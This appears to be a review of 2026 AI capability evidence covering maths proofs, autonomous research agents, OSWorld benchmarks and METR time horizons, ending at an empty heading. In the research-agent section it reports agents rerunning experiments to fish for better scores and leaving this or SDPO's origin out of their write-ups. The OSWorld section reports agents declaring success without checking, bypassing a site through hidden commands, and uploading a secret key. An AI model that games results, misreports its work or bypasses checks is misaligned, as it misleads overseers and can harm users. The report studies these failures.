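
HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review but was not yet in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a weakness that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and halving the strength reduces this to about 2⁶⁴, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to dispute the finding, withdrew the scheme the next day.

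In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics, one apparently with little human help. The first involves the modular bootstrap, a method for working out which two-dimensional quantum theories are mathematically consistent. The second concerns the Hawking–Page transition, in which hot radiation in a certain kind of model universe gives way to a black hole. Both results are calculations about theoretical models, so physicists can confirm them only by checking the mathematics.

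Ideas in chemistry and biology are harder to check than mathematical proofs. If a model proposes that a molecule will block an enzyme, someone has to make the molecule and test it to find out whether it does. The experiment may take months, and a contaminated sample may make it fail even when the idea is right. A company can let a model attempt thousands of theorems and have a proof checker reject the bad proofs overnight, but it can't test thousands of treatments on patients in the same way. The successes in mathematics are therefore weak evidence of how soon models will make comparable discoveries in the laboratory sciences.

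### Counting the failures

In a 2026 lecture, Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". A list of solved problems therefore doesn't show how often models succeed. Twenty proofs would be far more impressive if a model had tried 25 problems than if it had tried 20,000. Tao added that companies often leave out the cost and the amount of human help.

OpenAI's October release did include the number of problems attempted. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000. The 372 published results are 9% of these. OpenAI considers about 6% of the attempted problems fully solved, and about 4% have a complete Lean proof. Failed attempts also add to the cost. If they used as much computing as the successful ones, OpenAI spent nearly 11 times the quoted amount for each published result, or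 roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That would still be cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months that an open problem often takes.

But a success rate also depends on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had implied a rate of 45%. A fair comparison between models requires a list of problems fixed in advance, which Epoch AI created for its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website about Paul Erdős's questions, based on their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. Every unsolved problem counts as a failure.

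Five AI systems took part in the first round. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the others solved none. Two successes are too few to show that GPT-6 Astra is the best of the five. If all five were equally good and the two successes were distributed among them at random, one system would get both about one time in five.

The scores are also low partly because Bloom's list contains only problems that were still open in August 2026, which leaves out those that AI had solved earlier in the year. Humanity's Last Exam similarly excluded questions that models could answer at the time.

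GPT-6 Astra's score on research mathematics depends heavily on which problems it is given. It solved 3% of Bloom's problems, but in October it solved seven out of ten in a test by First Proof (2026), a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians already know. That run cost $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a harness built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and wrong answers lost points, so submitting nothing was better than guessing. Each First Proof problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages, whereas nobody knows whether any of Bloom's problems has a short solution.

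The Riemann hypothesis is a partial exception to the complaint about selective reporting. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this problem for decades as the warning sign to watch for. Critics therefore can't accuse Anthropic of picking an obscure problem afterwards because it suited the model. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. Even so, one success, with an expert guiding the search for months, is not enough to estimate how often models will solve other open problems.

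### Is solving the same as understanding?

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks. They said this harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is to understand it. The proxy used to work well because a person who proved a famous conjecture had to understand the proof and could explain the new ideas to others, whereas AI can produce a proof without anyone understanding it.

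The Riemann proof, released ten weeks later, is an extreme example. Maksym Radziwill, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". He also found "nonsensical statements" in Alpöge's four-page note. First Proof's graders saw a milder version of the problem in much shorter proofs. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct.

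Supporters of the work reply that understanding can come later, and the best evidence for this is OpenAI's 7/8 theorem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts unpacked the 199-page proof within two weeks, and quotes one mathematician who calls the implications "staggering". The Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, will take longer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres summarises, expects it to stand but thinks that distilling its ideas will take years.

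A theorem can also be useful before anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians have published many results that assume some version of the Riemann hypothesis, and those results are no longer conditional.

OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. This answers only part of the medallists' objection, because workshops may help mathematicians follow the proofs but would still leave AI companies to decide which problems get solved. An independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which advised OpenAI on the October release, called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of human understanding. The group also warned that the future of mathematical research can't consist only of making sense of what AI companies produce.

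## Can models carry out a research project on their own?

An open conjecture is a precise question, and a proof checker can check the answer. Most research projects start with a vaguer question and have no equally reliable way to check the answer.

Suppose a hospital uses a statistical model to predict which patients will get worse. If the mix of patients changes, the predictions may become less accurate for months before anyone sees the true outcomes. A researcher who wants to build an alarm for this has to decide which warning signs to try and find data in which patients have changed in realistic ways. If the alarm fails to go off when it should, the idea may be wrong, there may be too little data, or a bug may be feeding it the wrong column. She has to work out which before abandoning the idea. If the alarm then works on one data set out of twelve, she has to consider whether that was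 luck and report the other eleven results too.

In 2026, two groups gave AI agents whole projects of this kind. Both chose machine learning, where experiments consist of running code and require no physical work.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had thousands of dollars' worth of computing (3,000 hours on a specialised chip) and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

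*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a training method that gives a model more information about its mistakes. Usually, the only feedback a model gets when learning to program is whether its code passed, so code with one small mistake gets the same score as nonsense. SDPO shows the model its failed attempt again, along with feedback such as the error message, and recalculates the probability the model assigns to each part of the attempt. The part that caused the error should now get a lower probability. Training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without the feedback towards these better-informed ones. This takes little extra computation because the model doesn't have to write any new attempts.

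Neither agent found a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that kept to the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods the model already knew. Owen (2026) puts Claude Fable 5's figure at 2%, practically no improvement.

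The agents' own write-ups made their work look better than it was. When they got stuck, both agents reran almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If a method makes no difference and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this problem. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the agents' methods at length without making clear that they did little or were largely old. An employer would have needed a researcher to check everything, which removes much of the saving.

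Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its report, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score of all. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper, so the score could reflect better research ability or just memory of that paper. GPT-6 Astra built its method from a partial version of SDPO and searched the code it had been given for that name.

The newer models' failures are easier to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 also knew of SDPO and tried to implement it, but gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the published gain, nor did Claude Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Having the right idea was not enough, so at least part of the difficulty is getting it to work.

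The test has so far used only one human method, SDPO, which was successful. Many ideas that human researchers try also fail, so achieving 15% of SDPO's gain doesn't mean GPT-5.6 Sol is 15% as good as a typical researcher.

### Two papers, two rejections

Epoch AI could measure whether a training method worked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested projects that end in a paper, with no single number to improve. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same problems, graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

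One question was about a version of the hospital's alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The other was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in a harness called OpenClaw. For each project, it had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, further credit for experiments, and full web access.

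The alarm paper scored 1 and the personality paper 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. In the alarm project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent also proposed an alarm that did not use the model's internals. This alarm beat two existing methods on artificially altered data, scoring 0.76 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.60 on real changes in data. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre" and the writing so hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done.

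Both graders thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets and dropped them too soon. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The alarm agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left.

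The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Their papers were over the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

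The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the results were known, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Two projects can't establish a success rate. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, they would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. But the papers were far from acceptable, and the logs show similar mistakes in both. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. To guard against bias, the team published the reviews and logs, though one project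 had to stay partly confidential.

They also repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This time the agent used real data, but it again ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Unlike in Epoch AI's test, the agents here reported their failures honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result in the alarm project, but left its reruns out of its report in Epoch AI's test. Two cases are too few to explain the difference, though a likely reason is that Epoch AI asked for a higher score, while a paper can report that something didn't work.

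Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. If those limits also applied in Epoch AI's test, they may help explain the 2%.

### What does an accepted paper prove?

Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. This avoids prejudice against AI, and a few papers have passed review. Kirgis and colleagues describe three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 that were submitted to a workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold. A paper by another system, Zochi, was accepted at a major language-technology conference that year. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

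Acceptance is weak evidence of good research, though. In two experiments, NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Tao raised the same problem about AI in mathematics.

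If AI could judge research reliably, agents could use its verdicts to improve their own work, and evaluators would need fewer human experts. Two studies from October 2026 give mixed evidence on whether it can. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, then review them again with one serious flaw planted in each. The models caught between 17% and 60.5% of the planted flaws.

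Both results can be right, because a review can be clear, detailed and useful to an editor and still miss the one mistake that invalidates the paper. Human reviewers miss serious errors too, so Hamroun's figures don't show that people would have done better. One of the four models recommended major revision or rejection for every unaltered article. This is more worrying for an agent that relies on such reviews, because a verdict that never changes gives it no information about quality. The reviewer that rejected all of the agents' drafts in the NeurIPS projects may have the same problem, since it never had a good paper to accept.

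### Research with real materials

In the natural sciences, an agent also needs working equipment. Robots have run chemistry experiments for years, but they could usually follow only the procedures that engineers had set them up for. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a system that, given a scientific goal, plans the room, builds a simulated copy of it, programs the robots and runs the experiment. They tested it on a real synthesis of quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. This is one experiment, and people still set the goal, but the system did much of the engineering that people used to do beforehand.

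*From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) tested one part of this work and found that an agent turned scientists' requests into valid instructions for laboratory machines on the first attempt 97% of the time. The three laboratories were simulated. Real machines break down and need people to fix them, as the headline of Sisson's report for *Scientific American* (2026) suggests: "Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed".

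Scientific knowledge doesn't guarantee skill with instruments either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviews a study of AI agents that operated an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. Models that did well on questions about the field were not reliably good at the laboratory work. The study dates from 2025, so its scores are old, but the finding is a reason not to treat a score of 95% on GPQA Diamond as a sign of experimental skill.

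Some systems cover more of the scientific process. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) had experts evaluate their system, OpenScientist, on five biomedical case studies. In one, it used blood proteins to build a model that predicted patients' survival, and the predictions held up in a group of patients whose data had been kept back. Such a test is hard to pass by luck or good writing. The team says the system did in minutes what takes people months, though scientists had chosen the questions.

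Of these examples, the closest to a complete project comes from Eve, a robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that Eve, now equipped with language models and automated reasoning, could identify questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the outcomes. However, this is only one system, and it studied one of the best-understood organisms in biology. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, accepts that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but calls the evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment and back to a revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal".

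### Have newer models closed the gaps?

The remaining gap is smallest in engineering, at least when the experiments run on computers. These studies tested the choice of research question least, because people made that choice in nearly all of them. People still mostly choose the questions inside AI companies too, according to the *Technical primer* that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published on 30 November. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports a bolder estimate by Anthropic, that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Both accounts can be true if those few decisions set the priorities.

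Agents also have trouble producing new ideas that work. The AI company Prime Intellect gave several models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a research task in which they could measure each improvement. None found a fundamentally new method, and they differed widely in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. On the 18 engineering and science tasks in the innovation benchmark *InnoGym*, some agents found new approaches, but these were too fragile to produce large gains.

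At least one agent system has noticed that its measurements were misleading. In A-Evo Lab's *a evolve training*, an automated training system kept reaching record scores on an internal test while its results on an outside target stayed the same. It then changed its search to favour methods that did better on the target, even if they lowered the internal score. The problem was visible because the system had an outside target to compare against. The agents in the NeurIPS projects had no such target, only repeated negative reviews of their work.

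The clearest recent progress is in learning from failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues had compared their agents' inability to change course with a board game in which Claude Opus 4.8 and other models failed to improve even after 30 attempts. Ou has since found, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models improve substantially over 10 games. If this ability carries over to research, it would address one of the main reasons for the two rejections. But research gives less clear feedback than a game, because an unsuccessful experiment often doesn't show whether the idea or the test was at fault.

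It is less clear that agents have learned to use their time and money well. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), agents had to work out a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of scores. Claude Fable 5 was the best model when scores were scarce, but it did no better with the largest allowance of scores, and at that level it roughly matched the much older Claude Opus 4.6.

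The next generation of models did not report its work more honestly in Epoch AI's test. GPT-6 Astra got its top score with a method based on SDPO but did not mention SDPO in its write-up.

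## Can agents operate a computer as well as a person?

The best agents now outscore the students who set the human baseline on desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. They make a lot of progress on workflows that take an hour or two, but finish fewer than half of them. Both results come from OSWorld, a series of benchmarks led by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which tests agents in programs designed for a person using a screen, mouse and keyboard. Office work usually happens in such programs, while a research agent can do most of its work by writing code.

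### From an instruction to a score

The original *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks in browsers, office programs, image editors and other everyday software. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which testers can reset to the same starting state for every agent. A set-up script loads the files and opens the programs. The agent then receives an instruction and pictures of the screen, and responds with clicks, key presses or, in some harnesses, code. When it stops, another script checks the relevant files or settings to see whether the task succeeded.

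In one task, the agent has to copy a screenshot from the desktop into a document at the user's cursor. The set-up script opens the document in LibreOffice Writer, a word processor, and presses the down key eight times, which moves the cursor to the ninth line. The agent might then open the Insert menu, pick the image file and save the document. It must not click in the text first, because that would move the cursor, which is the only record of where the picture belongs. Finally, a script checks the document to determine whether the picture is in the right place.

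An agent could follow this task's instruction perfectly and still fail. If Writer was still loading when the key presses arrived, the cursor ended up on the wrong line before the agent did anything. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes this fault and many others. The lab had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them in April 2024, but AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems. Some websites had started to block agents as bots, and one had removed a download button that a task required.

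Some checking scripts also rejected good work. One task was to double the line spacing of the first two paragraphs, but the script accepted only one way of treating the empty line between them. The lab had labelled another task, changing the background of a code editor, as impossible until agents found an extension that did it. About ten people spent two months on repairs, and the lab released the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

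### From 12% to 86%

In 2024, people completed 72.4% of the original tasks, while the best model completed 12.2%. Models often couldn't figure out where to click or didn't know how the software worked. By summer 2025, the best agent scored 60.8% on the repaired version of the tasks.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results by a company that builds web agents, shows that an agent first beat the human score in December 2025. It scored 72.6%, but it made ten attempts at each task and picked one. When the same harness ran GPT-5, this method raised the score from 62.6% to 69.9%. Later models beat the human score without the extra attempts. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% in a single run, working only through the screen, and an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed had reached 90.2% with the help of code.

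The top scores are now close together. R&D World (2026) lists four Anthropic models from the first half of 2026 with scores between 83.4% and 85.4%.

The 72.4% human score came from computer science students who had basic software skills but hadn't seen the tasks or used the particular programs before, so it measures how well capable newcomers do. Someone who edits photographs for a living would presumably do better on the image-editing tasks, but agents don't have to outperform professionals like that to beat the human score.

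The human score also dates from before the repairs, and XLANG Lab reused it to compare people with agents on OSWorld-Verified. Faulty scripts may have rejected some of the students' correct work, so the students might have scored higher than 72.4% on the repaired tasks. The gap of nearly 14 points is probably too large to be entirely due to faulty scripts, but nobody can say how much of it is without retesting people.

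The tasks' short length matters more for predictions about jobs. OSWorld-Verified hardly tests whether an agent can carry information from one piece of work to the next, because few of its tasks involve more than two programs.

### Does an agent need the screen?

Many tasks that seem to test screen skills can be done without the screen. A person who wants to double the spacing of two paragraphs uses a menu, but an agent can run a short script that edits the document file directly.

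*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which two coding agents, which work through typed commands, attempted the OSWorld-Verified tasks without special software for controlling the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 54.0% of the tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 completed 49.9%. Working through the screen, the same two models had scored 78.7% and 78.0%. An audit raised the coding agents' scores to 71.8% and 68.5%, but the screen-based agents have no audited scores, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

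A high OSWorld score is therefore good evidence that an agent can complete short tasks on a computer, but weaker evidence that it could operate an old payroll system that can be used only through its graphical interface.

The harness also affects the results, as it does for other agents. In Yutori's list, Claude Opus 4.5 scored from 66.0% to 76.3% across four harnesses, all with a limit of 100 steps and one attempt per task. The difference was much larger for OpenAI's older model o3, which scored 23.0% by itself and 56.0% in a harness called Agent S2.5.

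The step limit can affect an agent's score just as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks when limited to 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better with 100 steps than with 50.

### Tasks that take an hour or two

In June 2026, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced *OSWorld 2.0*, a separate benchmark with 108 longer workflows. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls (single actions such as a click or a command) per task, compared with about 30 in the original. The virtual computer includes 31 imitation websites for services such as email, banking and visa applications. In some tasks new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to question a user simulated by a language model that answers from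 a fixed set of facts.

In one task, the agent must claim expenses for a conference trip. It reads the employer's travel policy to find the account code for each kind of expense, then searches the user's email for receipts. One receipt, for four nights in a rented flat, lists $1,846.00 for the stay, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes, and the agent must enter the total of $2,353.99. It must also check each amount against the bank account. The claim form requires an employee number, which appears only in an older expense report.

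One agent worked on an expense claim for 493 steps. It first read the policy, then found the receipts, wrote a script to produce three supporting documents, filled in five lines of expenses and submitted the claim. But it entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left out a few images of the evidence.

Workflows have about 27 checkpoints on average, with different weights, and a script tests them against the final state of the computer. A language model judges the few that a script can't, such as whether an email is appropriate. The expense claim earned a partial score of 76% but did not count as complete, because a complete workflow must pass every checkpoint. An employee could finish this claim in a few minutes if she knew what was wrong with it. Otherwise, she would have to check every receipt again.

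The human times are estimates. Two annotators each chose a time range for every task, and the estimate is the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose one to two hours and the other two to five, the midpoints would be 90 and 210 minutes, and the estimate about 137 minutes. Two people completed each task during quality checks, so the tasks are possible, but there is no human success rate to compare with the agents' scores.

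A small team, rather than professionals, wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials, manuals and practice. The team drew on online discussions and its own work experience. The tasks look realistic, but they were not sampled from the daily work of any occupation.

### How much do agents finish?

When OSWorld 2.0 launched, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first, completing 20.6% of tasks, although it had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The table adds later results from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, and one result that Anthropic reported itself.

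| Model | Complete | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, modified test | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same settings and doesn't explain why the scores differ. The higher score may leave out some tasks, since its exact value, 44.33%, is what 43 successes in 97 tasks would give. If so, 11 of the 108 tasks are missing, and counting them all as failures would lower the score to about 40%, still well above the other entry.

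Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, warns that an August release of the benchmark changed the tasks and grading, and that Anthropic made further changes for its test of Claude Fable 5.1. Neither list includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The share of completed tasks has clearly risen since June and may have doubled, but the exact increase is uncertain.

Readers also have to check which score a chart uses. Epoch AI plots the rate of complete success, while Steel.dev ranks agents by a score that gives partial credit, so the same run of Claude Opus 5 can appear as 31% or 68%.

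The step limit can affect which model looks better. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7% after 150 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 20.3%. With 500 steps, their scores were nearly the same, at 49.5% and 49.1%. GPT-5.5 sent several actions in each step and Claude Opus 4.7 sent one, so the 150-step limit allowed Claude Opus 4.7 far fewer actions.

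Longer tasks were harder, partly because small errors accumulate over many steps. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the four models compared completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which take a person at least 163 minutes. That is too few tasks to prove that the models can't complete ones this long, because an agent with a 10% chance of completing each one would fail all 17 about one time in six.

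Length is only part of the explanation, since even 24% is far below GPT-5.5's score on the two-minute tasks. Some fairly short workflows require skills that people take for granted. In a hotel booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person follows it with the mouse and closes it. An agent that works from still pictures may click where the close button was a few seconds earlier, and thinking longer doesn't help because the advertisement keeps moving.

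### Speed and cost

Agents have also been slow. For *OSWorld-Human* (2025), Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang worked out by hand the steps a person would need for each original OSWorld task, then compared 16 agents against them. Even the highest-scoring agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Tasks that people did in a few minutes could take an agent tens of minutes. Agents spent most of that time calling the model to plan the next action and review the last one. A step late in a task could take three times as long as one at the beginning.

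Newer agents may be faster than people on long tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes to reach 65.7%. The median human time is about 96 minutes. However, OpenAI simulated the delays and used only the tasks that run offline, and the agents' times include work they didn't finish. If a person has to spend an hour finding and correcting an agent's mistakes, most of the time saved is lost.

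The cost of each completed task should include the cost of failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempted task at launch, or roughly $350 per completed task. Steel.dev lists a newer agent, Sai, from Simular, which also worked on the benchmark. Simular says Sai costs $15.70 per attempted task and completes 28.25% of them, or about $56 per completed task.

### How long tasks go wrong

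Yuan and colleagues studied the records of the models available at launch. The agents could usually click, type and write code well enough, but they had trouble keeping track of the whole job.

One common failure was losing track of a constraint. The agent with the expense claim had read the travel policy by its ninth step but didn't start filling in the new form until almost 300 steps later. By the time it submitted the claim, it had lost some of the details. Yuan and colleagues suggest that agents often keep such details only in a compressed record of their own reasoning, where they can disappear.

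Agents also missed information that arrived during a task. In one task, the agent acts as an accountant's assistant and has to fill in purchase orders according to rules that a manager has posted in a chat. While the agent reads the requests, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the chat only once can therefore fill in orders using outdated rules. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late approval for one colleague's software.

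Some agents guessed when they should have asked the user. In one task, a student's visa application includes a bank certificate showing $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application without asking for the missing evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user and checked the new certificate before continuing.

The fourth failure was skipping verification. One agent had to make a 3D model of a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. At the end, it confirmed that the exported file existed and looked at the model from the front. The bracket looked plausible, but the diameter of its main cylinder was wrong, and the agent received a partial score of 35%. GPT-5.5 stopped too early or declared success without enough checking in 83% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 80%. GPT-5.5 labeled the runs, including its own, and people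 verified the labels.

Every launch model that Yuan and colleagues analysed spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. Yuan and colleagues expect more self-checking to bring large gains. That is plausible, but their analysis covers one run per model and can't show what would happen if an agent checked more. Agents may also have spent little effort on repairs because they didn't notice most of their errors, in which case more repair time would help little.

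Agents sometimes got around obstacles in ways that a user might not accept. When GPT-5.5 had trouble with the moving advertisement, it read the website's source code, found hidden commands and used them to open the checkout page directly. It received full marks because it ended with the right room selected. Such a shortcut may be harmless in a spreadsheet, but in a payment system it could bypass a necessary check.

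An agent can also do damage while earning a full score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished a machine-learning project and uploaded the code to a shared site, passing every checkpoint for the task. But it had uploaded a file containing a secret access key, planted as a test, even though it had seen the key when it read the file.

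## How long a task can an agent finish alone?

The best public models succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. This estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. On OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, the four models compared at launch completed none of the desktop workflows that take a person nearly three hours or more. Those models are several months older, but the kind of task also makes a large difference.

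METR's time horizon is the length of task at which it predicts that a model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Length means the time a skilled person would need, and it serves as a measure of difficulty. A 27-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its estimates, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

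### From human times to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest is to pick out which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for the computer), which takes a person about three seconds. A one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, with only a few examples to show the rules. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by moving its calculations to a graphics chip.

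METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful professionals' times, so times of 2 and 4.5 hours give a length of 3 hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or times from quality checks.

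The agent then attempts every task six times. A program scores each attempt, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. If the agent succeeds in four of its six runs at the three-hour task, its success rate on that task is 67%. Success rates vary a lot from task to task, but they generally fall as tasks get longer.

METR summarises the results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities:

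p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and h and b are the numbers that best fit the curve to the results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 80%.

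People fail at these tasks too. In HCAST, the largest of the three collections that Kwa and colleagues used, only 286 of 558 timed human attempts succeeded. METR ignores the failures when it calculates task lengths. One of the paper's main authors explains in a later note for METR that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But when someone gives up after six hours, we know the task would have taken them longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) takes failed attempts into account and estimates that the models' horizons are 28% to 47% longer.

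### What about 80% or 99%?

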